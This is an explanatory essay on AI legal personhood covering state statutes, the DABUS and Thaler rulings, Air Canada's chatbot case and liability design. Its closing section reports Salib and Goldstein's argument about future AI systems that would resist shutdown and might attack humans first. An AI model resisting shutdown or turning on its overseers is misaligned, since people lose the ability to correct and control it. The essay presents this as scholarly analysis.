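Supporters mainly want to keep people responsible for what AI systems do. Maynard said he wanted Oklahoma to act early so that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told SAN that if a program had legal personality, its builders might argue that they were not responsible for its actions. In *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, Terjesen and Ryall (2026) argue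 that the legislators are drawing "a necessary line" and are not afraid of technology.

The law professor Sital Kalantry reaches the same conclusion about personhood, although she thinks the legislators' reasons are inconsistent. For *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (2025), she interviewed Utah's sponsor and corresponded with Nichols, and found that both tied personhood to being biologically human. That reason cannot explain why companies are legal persons. Her own objection, which resembles that of the EU's expert group, is that victims might be able to sue only the AI system, which might have no money.

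This is a good reason not to make AI systems legal persons, but a weaker reason to pass a law against AI personhood, because companies do not need it to avoid paying. A developer can already argue that it took reasonable care and that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do, and someone who runs an AI system can put it in a company with few assets. The four enacted laws leave both options open.

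In California, according to Kalantry, a defendant cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. That rule can already help someone injured by an AI system, whereas Utah's law would help only if a court was about to recognise the system as a person. Ohio's bill contains both kinds of rule, which makes it the most useful of the exclusion bills for victims, despite its drafting problems.

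### The argument that the laws are premature

An article in AI Frontiers argues that a limited form of legal personality might one day be useful. If an AI agent could own property, a court could take some of it away when the agent broke the law, and the agent might behave better as a result. Nobody knows whether this would work. The article acknowledges that agents with property rights might also accumulate wealth and power in ways that harm people. It does not recommend personhood for today's language models, but argues that legislators should keep the option open.

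Rost puts the objection more strongly, writing that every such law "closes the question of AI personhood permanently". This is incorrect, since all four are ordinary statutes that a legislature can repeal. Utah's law includes the legislature among the bodies that may not grant personhood, but one legislature cannot bind the next, so a future majority could amend the law or override it with a new one.

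The critics' political argument is stronger. Legislators rarely return to a law that causes no visible trouble, and a member who proposed repealing this one would seem to be campaigning for robot rights. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a study of the bills, reports that they have met almost no organised opposition and received little input from experts.

Even so, these laws probably do little to prevent useful forms of AI legal personhood. Any such form would need a statute anyway, to decide how the systems register, where their money comes from and who insures them, and legislators could repeal the exclusion law in the same bill. The exclusion laws mainly prevent judges from recognizing AI systems as legal persons, and judges cannot set up a register or an insurance scheme.

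Rost suggests a compromise in which Oklahoma's bill would have expired after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or would have been reviewed if a scientific body such as the National Academies found that the evidence had changed. Supporters would lose almost nothing, because AI systems were not persons before these laws and would not become persons when one expired.

### Whether any case has turned on these laws

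No court seems to have decided a case based on an exclusion statute. American courts have refused to treat AI systems as inventors or authors, but they relied on the wording of federal patent and copyright law.

The one known lawsuit challenges Utah's law. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which asks courts to recognise rights for animals such as elephants and chimpanzees, sued the state, its governor and its attorney general in January 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional. According to Rost, part of the group's case is that the legislature has taken over a decision that belongs to the courts. The case was still pending when he wrote in 2026.

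The separation-of-powers argument is awkward for judges. Liebman notes that when animal rights groups have asked courts to recognise an animal as a person, the courts have often replied that this is a matter for the legislature. Utah's legislature has now passed a law on it. If the group won, Utah's courts could consider the question again, but the ruling would not itself make any animal or AI system a person.

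### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, took a position on AI personality before any of the four American states did. Its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in November 2021, advises governments that ultimate responsibility must always lie with natural or legal persons and that AI systems should not be given legal personality.

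The recommendation is soft law. It is addressed to governments, its advice on legal personality uses the word "should", and UNESCO cannot punish a country that ignores it. The United States was not a member in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

In the same paragraph, UNESCO asks governments to introduce liability rules for AI where necessary, or to clarify the ones they have. The exclusion statutes in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee contain no such rules, so a person injured by an AI system there has to rely on the same negligence and product liability law as before.

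## Court rulings on AI as inventor, author and defendant

Several courts have had to decide, without an exclusion statute, whether an AI system fits a word such as "inventor" or "author" in an older law. Most of these cases come from Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist from Missouri, who applied for patents around the world that named his AI system DABUS as the inventor. He also tried to register the copyright in a picture with an AI system as its author. Appeal courts in the United States, Britain, Australia, Germany and Japan have ruled that an inventor must be a human being. South Africa granted him a patent, but its patent office checks only the paperwork.

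### What Thaler asked for

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to exploit an invention for a limited time. The right to apply for one belongs first to the inventor, and a company normally has to get it from the inventor, for example through an employment contract or a written assignment. Thaler therefore had to show that DABUS could be an inventor and that its right to apply had passed to him.

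DABUS stands for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience". Thaler says it came up with two inventions, a food container with a fractal surface and a light for attracting attention in emergencies, and that he contributed nothing to either idea. He never asked for DABUS to own the patents. In the United States, he signed the inventor's statement on DABUS's behalf and then filed a document assigning all of DABUS's rights to himself.

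The American and British patent offices did not challenge his account of how the inventions came about, and in Australia the two sides agreed on it. Judges in these countries therefore ruled without deciding whether the inventions really had no human inventor, as he claimed.

### The American and British rulings

The main American patent ruling is *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), in which the Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals, held that an inventor must be a human being. The judges said the Patent Act answered the question, so they did not need to consider the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems. Since 2011 the Act has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered something. The Supreme Court had already held, in a case about another statute, that "individual" means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Patent Act also requires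 inventors to declare that they believe they are the original inventor, and in that requirement it refers to the inventor as "himself or herself", not "itself".

Thaler relied on another section, under which "whoever" invents something may obtain a patent, because "whoever" can include companies. The judges replied that this section is subject to the rest of the Act, including the definition of an inventor. They added that being able to infringe patents does not mean that companies can invent.

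The same court had previously ruled that companies and states cannot be inventors. A drug company is a legal person and may own thousands of patents, but the law does not treat it as the inventor of any of its drugs. Being a legal person is therefore not enough to be an inventor, and the court would still have ruled against DABUS if Congress had given AI systems the legal status of companies.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in April 2023, as Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision* reported.

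The UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Thaler in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). The judges held that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person. They also rejected his argument that owning DABUS entitled him to the patents.

That argument came from an old rule of property law called accession. If a farmer owns a tree, he also owns the apples that grow on it. Thaler's lawyers argued that the owner of a machine should own its inventions in the same way. The court replied that an invention is not tangible property like an apple, and that they were wrong to assume DABUS could invent.

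Thaler lost in the Court of Appeal by two to one, with the judges divided over how much a patent office should check. Spoor & Fisher's *DABUS the rise of the inventive machines* explains that even the judge who sided with Thaler accepted that only a person could be an inventor. That judge thought an applicant had only to state honestly who they believed the inventor was, and that the patent office should not examine the answer further.

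### Australia's reversal

Thaler's only known court victory on naming a machine as inventor was in Australia and lasted less than nine months. On 30 July 2021, a Federal Court judge ruled that an AI system could be an inventor. Australia's Patents Act does not define "inventor", and the judge reasoned that the word could cover a thing that invents, just as "dishwasher" can mean a machine or a person. He thought Thaler could derive his right to the patent from owning and operating DABUS.

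Five judges of the Federal Court of Australia overturned this on 13 April 2022 in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler*. Under section 15 of the Act, a patent can go to the inventor, someone entitled to an assignment, someone who derives title from either of them, or the legal representative of any of these people who has died. The first judge had treated these as separate routes, so Thaler could qualify under the third without a human inventor under the first. The appeal judges held that every route must start with a human inventor. They added that something without a legal identity cannot assign a right to anyone.

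The appeal judges' reading of the section is better, because the first judge's reading depends on a right passing from a machine that could never hold it. But the first ruling shows that a court could call an AI system an inventor without making it a person. The parties had agreed that DABUS was neither a natural nor a legal person, and Thaler would have owned the patent under that ruling.

Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in November 2022. According to Spoor & Fisher, the court said the case was "not the appropriate vehicle" for the questions Thaler wanted to raise. A case in which the parties disagreed about who made the invention might be more suitable.

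### Germany's compromise

Thaler did better in Germany because he was willing to name himself. He offered the courts several versions of his application:

1. DABUS is the inventor, "c/o Stephen L. Thaler, PhD".
2. The application names no inventor at all.
3. Thaler is the inventor, but the description of the invention says that an AI system called DABUS created it.
4. Thaler is the inventor, with a note that he prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

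In *DABUS* (2024), the German Federal Court of Justice rejected Thaler's first three requests and accepted the fourth. The third and fourth look very similar, but the third left it unclear whether Thaler was claiming to be the inventor. The fourth made clear that he was, and that DABUS was only a means he had used. The note about DABUS could stay in the paperwork, but the court called it "legally irrelevant" and it gave DABUS no legal status.

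To be the inventor in Germany, a person who used AI must have significantly influenced the overall result, but their contribution doesn't have to be inventive by itself. For example, a chemist could probably name herself as the inventor if she trained an AI system on data about glues, asked it for one that works under water, and picked the best of its 40 suggestions. This would probably be true even if she would never have thought of the formula herself. The court did not decide whether her employer could name someone who merely owned the system.

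The judges thought there would always be some human to name, because no AI system in 2024 looked for inventions without human preparation or influence. If a later system chose its own research problem and solved it, the nearest human contribution might be paying for the computers, and the court would have to answer the question it left open.

German patent examiners do not normally check whether the named inventor actually made the invention. If a chemist is named as the inventor of something her colleague invented, the colleague has to bring a claim against her. An AI system cannot bring such a claim, so an applicant who exaggerates his own role at its expense may never have to defend that account. The ruling makes it easier to patent inventions made with AI, but gives applicants little reason to be precise about who or what invented them.

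In December 2021, the European Patent Office also refused to accept DABUS as an inventor. Its appeal board said it knew of no case law that would stop a machine's owner or user from naming himself as the inventor.

### Japan and Canada

Japan's courts reached the same result as the others. The Intellectual Property High Court ruled in January 2025 that only inventions by natural persons qualify for patents. The Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal on 4 March 2026, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese software information centre. SOFTIC expects legislation to settle whether AI inventions should get protection. Yabe (2025), in *AI as an Inventor of Patents?*, notes that the case was formally only about how to fill in the inventor's name, but that the judges examined the whole Patent Act to decide who could be an inventor.

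Canada's patent commissioner refused the food container application in 2025 because an AI system is not an inventor and Thaler was not its "legal representative", as the Canadian act required him to be. Thaler appealed to the Federal Court. According to Mondaq's *AI inventor coming to Canada maybe not*, a decision was expected in 2026 and the case might go on to higher courts.

### Why the South African patent proves little

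South Africa granted Thaler patent number 2021/03242 on 28 July 2021, two days before he won in Australia. The patent names DABUS as the inventor and states that an AI system generated the invention autonomously. The patent belongs to Thaler, so DABUS cannot license it, sell it or sue anyone for copying the container. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) misleadingly describes this as the first time an AI system "was granted patent rights as an inventor".

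The grant is also weak evidence that South African law recognises an AI system as an inventor. The patent office checks whether the applicant has filed the right documents, but it does not carry out substantive examination, which in other countries includes checking whether an invention is new and not obvious. The IPKat's *Artificial Intelligence system as inventor in South African patent application* (2021) explains that naming an inventor is one of the formal requirements, so an application that names one has already met much of what a grant requires.

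Spoor & Fisher, a firm of South African patent attorneys, points out that an applicant who is not the inventor must prove that he acquired the right to apply. Thaler's forms contained no assignment from DABUS and no explanation of how he had acquired that right, and the firm thinks the patent office should have rejected the application for this reason alone. It adds that the South African act refers to the inventor as "him" and as a "person", although it does not define "person".

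Adams & Adams, another South African firm, is more sympathetic to the office. Its *AI as Inventor Article* reports that an international treaty and an earlier office directive apparently limited what the registrar could do. If so, the grant is even weaker evidence, because the registrar was not free to decide whether a machine could be an inventor.

The scholars Thaldar and Naidoo, whose view the IPKat summarises, make a serious argument that the result was right. They note that South African courts interpret a statute in light of its purpose, so a court should ask why the law requires an inventor's name and whether naming DABUS defeats that purpose. A South African court might accept this argument, but the patent office could issue the patent without considering it.

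Morrison Foerster's *AI as a Patent Inventor* notes that third parties can challenge the South African patent in court. If Thaler sued a company in Cape Town for selling a similar container, the company could ask the court to revoke the patent, arguing that it names no valid inventor. A South African judge would then have to decide what "inventor" means, as judges elsewhere already have. Thaler also mentioned the patent to the Federal Circuit, which replied that the South African patent office had not been interpreting the US Patent Act.

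### A picture without a human author

In 2019 Thaler applied to register US copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture generated by an AI system he called the "Creativity Machine". He listed the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and on 18 March 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

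The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author", so the judges looked at what the rest of the Act assumes about authors:

| What the Act provides | Why it does not fit a machine |
|---|---|
| Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists | A machine cannot own property |
| It normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years | A machine has no life in this sense |
| Some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren | A machine has no family |
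| Transferring copyright requires the owner's signature | A machine cannot legally sign |
| Unpublished works have protection whatever the author's nationality or domicile | A machine has neither |
| Joint authors must intend to combine their contributions | A machine, in the court's view, intends nothing |
| Machines and computer programs appear as tools that have owners | An author uses tools |

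None of these provisions is decisive by itself. Many authors have no children, and in the nineteenth century married American women could be authors even though the law did not let them own their copyrights. The judges relied on all of the provisions together. They also noted that the Copyright Office had explicitly required a human author since 1973, and inferred that Congress used "author" in the same sense in 1976.

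The ruling would therefore probably stand even if one or two of these arguments failed. If Congress let AI systems own property, the first row would no longer apply, but the Act would still measure the length of copyright by a human lifetime. If researchers showed that an AI system had intentions, that would affect only one row.

Thaler's best counterexample was that when a company's employee writes a manual at work, the Act treats the company as the author. He argued that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee. The judges pointed out that under the Act the employer is "considered the author", which allows the rights in a work originally created by a human to pass to the employer, whereas the machine's picture had no human author.

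### What the copyright ruling left open

The D.C. Circuit's ruling requires the author of a copyrighted work to be a human being, but allows that person to use an AI system to make it. For example, an illustrator who generates a forest with AI, repaints half of it and adds her own characters may well have a copyright in at least some of the result. The judges did not say how much she has to do herself, an issue Thaler's application did not raise. They mentioned that the Copyright Office had refused to protect the AI-generated images in a comic book, and that some people disagreed with such decisions.

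Stephen Thaler argued in court that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but he had told the Copyright Office that the picture had no traditional human author. The judges held that he had given up the argument by not making it earlier. Someone who claims the same kind of picture as her own work from the start could still test that argument.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about patents. The questions in the DABUS case were relatively clear-cut only because no human took part in the inventive process. Usually a person and an AI system both contribute, and it may be impossible to separate their contributions afterwards. Thaler chose a case with no human contribution to force a decision about machines, so the rulings give little guidance to people who use AI in ordinary research and design.

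The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case in May 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear it on 2 March 2026, without comment, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, says this ends Thaler's case, "at least for now". The refusal leaves the appeal court's ruling in place but does not mean the Supreme Court agrees with it.

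### Air Canada's chatbot

Thaler wanted judges to recognise what his machine had done, whereas Air Canada wanted to avoid liability for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it also linked to a page on the website stating that the airline did not accept claims after the trip.

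Moffatt bought tickets there and back for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still would not pay. It said it had offered a C$200 coupon instead.

Moffatt took the claim to a small claims tribunal, without a lawyer. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that:

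- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care
- the information was untrue or misleading
- Air Canada had been negligent in giving it
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it
- this had caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission". He said the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

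News reports often give the "separate legal entity" argument as Air Canada's own words, but it was Rivers's interpretation. The airline argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. This was a stranger argument, because companies are normally liable for what their employees tell customers at work. If a human clerk had given Moffatt the same wrong answer by telephone, Air Canada would have faced the same liability, even though the clerk is a legal person.

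Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Having the correct information on another page did not excuse the airline, because a customer has no reason to trust one part of a website more than another. The two flights would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement fare, so Rivers awarded Moffatt the C$650.88 difference from the price paid. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the total to C$812.02.

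The decision is sensible, but it is more famous than its legal weight justifies. It comes from a small claims tribunal, and higher courts do not have to follow it. An employee argued the case for Air Canada, which also provided very little evidence. The airline did not explain what kind of chatbot it used, so it is unclear whether the wrong answer came from a language model or from a script an employee wrote. It also cited its contract terms without producing them.

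The tribunal applied a standard of reasonable care, which does not make companies liable for every mistake a chatbot makes. An airline might have a defence if it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected errors quickly. It might also have one if the chatbot offered a flight to Toronto for one dollar, since a customer could hardly rely on that offer reasonably.

### Other attempts to avoid responsibility

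In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's software, which employers use to screen applications, discriminated against him. Workday argued that it was only a software supplier and not covered by the discrimination laws he relied on. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let part of the case continue on the theory that the company, rather than its software, had acted as the employers' agent. The judge saw no reason to treat decisions by software differently from decisions by people, because doing so could make the discrimination laws useless.

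In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to accept this argument at such an early stage, and allowed product liability claims based on the app's design to proceed. Neither judge found the company liable. Both claims were against companies, and neither ruling depended on whether the AI system had a legal status of its own.

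### What a legislature could still change

None of these rulings prevents a legislature from making an AI a legal person. The UK Supreme Court said it was only interpreting the 1977 act, not deciding whether inventions by autonomous machines should be patentable. The D.C. Circuit said Congress and the Copyright Office would have time to deal with machines like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, when they arose.

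The Australian judges, by contrast, thought that legislators should consider AI inventions "with some urgency", and listed some of the choices. If an AI system can be an inventor, the patent might go to the owner of the computer, the developer of the software, the owner of the copyright in the code or the supplier of the data. Legislators might also have to change the test of whether an invention is obvious. The test is based on a hypothetical human worker who is skilled but uninventive, and many more things may be obvious to a machine that can try a million combinations overnight.

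A legislature could make all of these choices without giving AI systems legal personality. It could, for example, let a patent name an AI system as the inventor and give the patent to the system's operator. It could also make AI systems legal persons but not let them be inventors, as American law does with companies.

American copyright law may be harder to change. The Constitution allows Congress to give exclusive rights to "Authors and Inventors", and the Copyright Office argues that "authors" means human beings. The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether the Office is right. If it is, Congress could not use this power to make an AI system an author, even if it had made the system a legal person.

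## How AI personhood would change what developers owe

A legislature that made AI systems legal persons would also have to decide what happens to the people and companies that are liable for them now. Someone harmed by a robot would care far more about that decision than about the robot's new status. There are three main designs, and a legislature could combine them:

- Replacement. The robot is liable instead of its developer.
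- Joint liability. The robot and the developer are both liable, and the victim can collect the whole sum from either.
- Compulsory insurance. The robot is liable, and the law requires a policy that pays its debts.

People who argue about AI personhood often have different legal arrangements in mind. In 2018, critics of electronic personality mostly objected to making the robot liable instead of its developer, while supporters mostly described compulsory insurance.

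### One fire under three laws

Suppose a household robot leaves a tea towel on a hot stove, and the fire does €400,000 of damage to a family's home. The robot is a legal person with a €100,000 fund in its own name. A court decides that the robot owes the family the full €400,000.

Under replacement, the family collects €100,000 and cannot sue the developer, even if the developer has billions. It still has a judgment against the robot for the other €300,000, but it loses that money because a household robot has no wages to pay from.

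Under joint liability, the family can claim all the money in the fund and the remaining €300,000 from the developer, or claim the full amount from the developer.

Under compulsory insurance, a policy worth at least €300,000 covers everything the fund does not. If the law required only €250,000 of cover, the family would lose €50,000. Legislators do set low minimums, such as the $100,000 of cover Florida requires for a delivery robot.

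| Design | From the robot's fund | From the developer | From the insurer | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | €100,000 | €0 | €0 | €300,000 |
| Joint liability | €100,000 | €300,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Insurance, €300,000 of cover | €100,000 | €0 | €300,000 | €0 |
| Insurance, €250,000 of cover | €100,000 | €0 | €250,000 | €50,000 |

If the family has home insurance, its insurer will pay for the repairs and take over the claim. The insurer then loses the unpaid €300,000, and other homeowners eventually cover that loss through their premiums.

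Under joint liability, the family gets €400,000 whether or not the robot is a legal person, as long as the developer can pay. The robot's personhood helps the family only if the developer goes bankrupt, because the developer's other creditors could not take money that belongs to the robot. A compensation fund or an insurance policy would provide the same protection without creating a new kind of person.

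If the robot in a fire like this one was defective, an EU country could not make the robot liable in place of its manufacturer, because Directive 2024/2853 makes the manufacturer liable and forbids national law to cap what it owes. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution would have protected the family less well. Paragraph 52 opposed any limit on compensation imposed only because a robot caused the damage, but it made an exception for damage to property.

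### Why a cap makes fires more likely

The unpaid €300,000 also affects how the developer designs the robot. Suppose fitting a heat sensor and extra shut-off controls would cost the developer €20,000 per robot and cut the chance of such a fire over the robot's life from 10% to 2%. The developer's expected damages are the chance of a fire multiplied by what a fire would cost it.

| Who bears the loss | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
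|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, fully liable | 10% × €400,000 = €40,000 | 2% × €400,000 = €8,000 | €32,000 |
| Developer, liable only up to the fund | 10% × €100,000 = €10,000 | 2% × €100,000 = €2,000 | €8,000 |
| Family, when the fund is the limit | 10% × €300,000 = €30,000 | 2% × €300,000 = €6,000 | €24,000 |

A fully liable developer fits the sensor because it spends €20,000 to save €32,000. If its loss is capped at the fund, the sensor saves it only €8,000, so it will skip the sensor if it counts only its own costs. The other €24,000 of benefit would go to the family, which has no say in the design. Without the sensor, the total expected cost is €40,000 in fire damage. With it, the total is €28,000, made up of €20,000 for the sensor and €8,000 for the fires that still happen.

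The result is the same with more realistic figures than a one in ten chance of the robot burning the house down. If the precaution costs €200 and cuts the chance from 0.1% to 0.02%, the savings are €320 and €80.

A required fund may be large enough to make developers take precautions but too small to compensate their victims. The €20,000 sensor reduces the chance of a fire by 8 percentage points, so it pays for itself if a fire would cost the developer more than €250,000 (€20,000 ÷ 0.08). A legislature could therefore get the sensor fitted by requiring a fund of €260,000, but the family would still be €140,000 short after a fire.

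Even the €8,000 figure holds only if the developer gets unused money back from the fund or has to refill it after a fire. If the developer pays in €100,000 when it sells the robot and cannot get any of it back, a fire costs it nothing more, so the precaution saves it no money.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. People whose assets would not cover the harm they might cause take too little care to prevent it. Developers have other reasons to prevent fires, such as their reputation and the cost of a recall. These probably matter a lot to a famous company, and less to one that plans to sell a single model and close.

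### How joint liability and premiums change the result

Joint liability restores the developer's incentive if the developer itself put the money into the fund. A fire then costs the developer €400,000 in total, so it fits the sensor, which saves it €32,000.

It works less well if someone else, such as the robot's owner, filled the fund and the fund pays first. A fire then costs the developer €300,000, so the sensor saves the developer €24,000, which is still enough to justify installing it. But if the fund held €200,000 of other people's money, the sensor would save the developer only €16,000, and the developer would skip it. The larger fund would make the developer less careful, even though the family was fully compensated. To prevent this, a legislature could let the robot's fund recover its payments from the developer.

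Joint liability also works only if the developer has money. A start-up with €50,000 in the bank adds little to the family's chances of compensation, and it will not worry much about a €300,000 debt it could never pay.

Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of developers who can't afford to pay full damages, provided the premium reflects the risk. If a policy covers the whole €400,000, an insurer that understands the robot will charge about €40,000 without the sensor and €8,000 with it, plus the insurer's own costs. The developer fits the sensor because it saves €32,000 on the premium. If the insurer charges the same for every robot, the developer gets no discount for the sensor and doesn't fit it, although the family is still paid in full.

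The insurer's discount only has to exceed €20,000, which is five eighths of the true difference in risk. But insurers base such discounts on accident records, and a new kind of robot has none. South Korean insurers, for example, had little experience of delivery robots when cover became compulsory in 2023. A regulator can help by requiring developers to report accidents.

When the owner pays the insurance premium, as with a car, the developer benefits from the sensor only if buyers compare premiums and pay more for a safer robot.

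### Robots as liability shields

The best-known academic case against AI personhood is *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, a computer scientist and two lawyers. The paper calls AI personhood "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome". It warns that if robots were legal persons, people might use them to shield themselves from liability, and robots might violate people's rights with nobody able to hold the robots to account.

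Bryson and colleagues considered making developers put money into an account for each robot, but objected that money can leave an account as easily as it enters one. Once compensating the family for the fire has emptied the account, a neighbour whose flat the same robot floods a month later gets nothing. The law has other ways to deal with a person who cannot pay, from a forced apology to prison, but they thought these would be useless or unsatisfying against a robot.

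Their precedent was the International Tin Council, a body with its own legal personality that governments had set up to steady the price of tin. When it ran out of money in 1985, it owed banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds, and the English courts refused to make the member governments pay. The creditors later recovered part of the money in a settlement. The case is more worrying because the governments had not set out to cheat anyone, so a badly designed legal person can leave creditors unpaid even when nobody intends it.

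The strongest reply is that developers can already limit their liability through companies. A robot developer can put its robots into a subsidiary funded with €100,000, and the parent company will normally owe nothing beyond that. If the law accepts this limit for a company that runs robots, it is hard to see why the same limit would be scandalous for a robot.

Limited liability, though, does not protect a company from paying for its own mistakes. If the parent designed the robot and the subsidiary only runs it, the family can still sue the parent over the design. Replacement would remove that claim, so it would protect developers better than company law does, unless the subsidiary also designs and makes the robots.

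Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay for harm the company caused. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York pedestrian who had been badly injured by a taxi alleged that its owner had divided his business among ten companies, each with two taxis and the legal minimum of $10,000 of insurance per taxi. New York's highest court held that keeping too little money in the company did not by itself make the owner personally liable, but it let the pedestrian try again with better evidence of abuse. It thought the legislature should raise the minimum insurance if it was too low. Ohio's bill on AI personhood would limit such claims against parent companies to three grounds, which the victim would have to prove.

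English courts are even more reluctant to ignore the separation between companies, but they allow a claim that the parent company was itself careless. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue the British parent of a copper mine over polluted water, because the parent had arguably been involved in running the mine. That approach suits AI well, since the developer usually knows the system best and often controls its updates.

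A robot has no shareholders, so a court would have to adjust these doctrines to apply them to one. If legislators chose replacement, the statute would have to specify who is liable for what the robot owes, and when. The argument by Bryson and colleagues is very strong against replacement but much weaker against joint liability, because the family can then always sue a human-run company. Bryson and colleagues could reply that personhood is unnecessary in that case, since the company would be paying anyway.

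### Companies without members

Lifeboat Foundation's *Your Software Could Have More Rights Than You* disputes the common assumption that AI personhood would need a new law or a court ruling. The best-known argument that existing law is enough comes from Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, who set it out in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and in a longer article the next year.

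An LLC, or limited liability company, is an American type of company whose owners are called members. The members can decide almost everything about how it works in an operating agreement. Bayern's method uses that freedom:

1. A woman sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She leaves the company and nobody replaces her.

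The company can still own a house, hire a plumber and sue a tenant, and the software makes all the company's decisions. The software controls a legal person without becoming one, which would be just as good for most practical purposes.

The main objection is that, under the model LLC statute many states have copied, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replied that the founder could override this rule in the operating agreement, because the statute does not list it among the rules an agreement cannot change. Matthew Scherer disputed this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). No court seems to have decided the point, and a judge would probably be reluctant to find that legislators had allowed self-owning software by leaving a rule off that list.

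Bayern also suggested setting up two LLCs, each of which is the other's only member. Each company then has a member, so the 90-day rule does not apply. This version is harder to challenge on the wording of the law, but a judge could still call it a sham.

The method would be more difficult elsewhere. British companies and the most common type of German company must have at least one human director. A director could agree to sign whatever the software decided, but she would breach her duties if she never used her own judgment.

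For a victim, the effect of such a company is usually similar to joint liability. If such a company owns the robot that burned down the house, the family can claim the company's €100,000 and sue the developer over a defect for the rest. But if the company also developed the robot, the family may have nobody else to sue. Even if a court wanted to look behind the company, it has no members and its founder left years ago.

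Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, accepted that Bayern's method could work and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies run only by software would do best in crime, because they have the greatest advantage there over human competitors, such as drug dealers, who fear prison. A company would give the software a name, a bank account and a way to trade without revealing that no human was in charge.

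He thought governments could do little about it, for four reasons. Software can control most types of company in most countries, a company can quickly move to another jurisdiction, governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and states that compete for registrations have a reason not to ask.

Congress dealt with part of the third problem with a law requiring most small companies to report their real owners. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so LoPucki's point about American companies is about as strong as it was in 2018.

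A better reply is that criminal software is easier to deal with when it runs a company. A court can freeze the company's account, seize its property and order it to dissolve. None of these measures works on a program that has no company and uses stolen identities and cryptocurrency instead. LoPucki is probably right that crime would attract software-run companies, but criminals can already hide behind companies, and software can hire those criminals.

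Statutes that deny personhood to AI systems, in states such as Utah, may not block Bayern's approach, because the legal person in it is the LLC. Ohio's bill would go further by barring AI systems from managing companies.

### AI rights as a safety measure

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, defend AI personhood mainly for the sake of human safety rather than compensation. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they consider future AI systems that can plan long-term and have goals people do not share. Humans would want to shut such a system down, and the system would want to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein argue that each side would do better by attacking first, although both would be better off at peace.

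This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides harm each other because neither can safely hold back. Salib and Goldstein use formal models, but a few invented numbers can illustrate the dilemma. The first number in each box is what humans get, and the second is what the AI system gets.

| | The AI system keeps the peace | The AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
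| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system holds back, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI system attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Humans do better by attacking in either case, and so does the AI system, so both attack and each gets 1.

Salib and Goldstein would change the payoffs by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them, as companies can. Humans and AI systems could then make many small deals over a long period, and either side would lose all future deals if it attacked. If this raised the payoff from peace from 3 to 6 for each side, while attacking a peaceful partner brought only 4, neither side would have a reason to attack first. They think a simple right not to be harmed, like the protection animals get from cruelty laws, would have little effect because it gives neither side anything to gain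 from the other.

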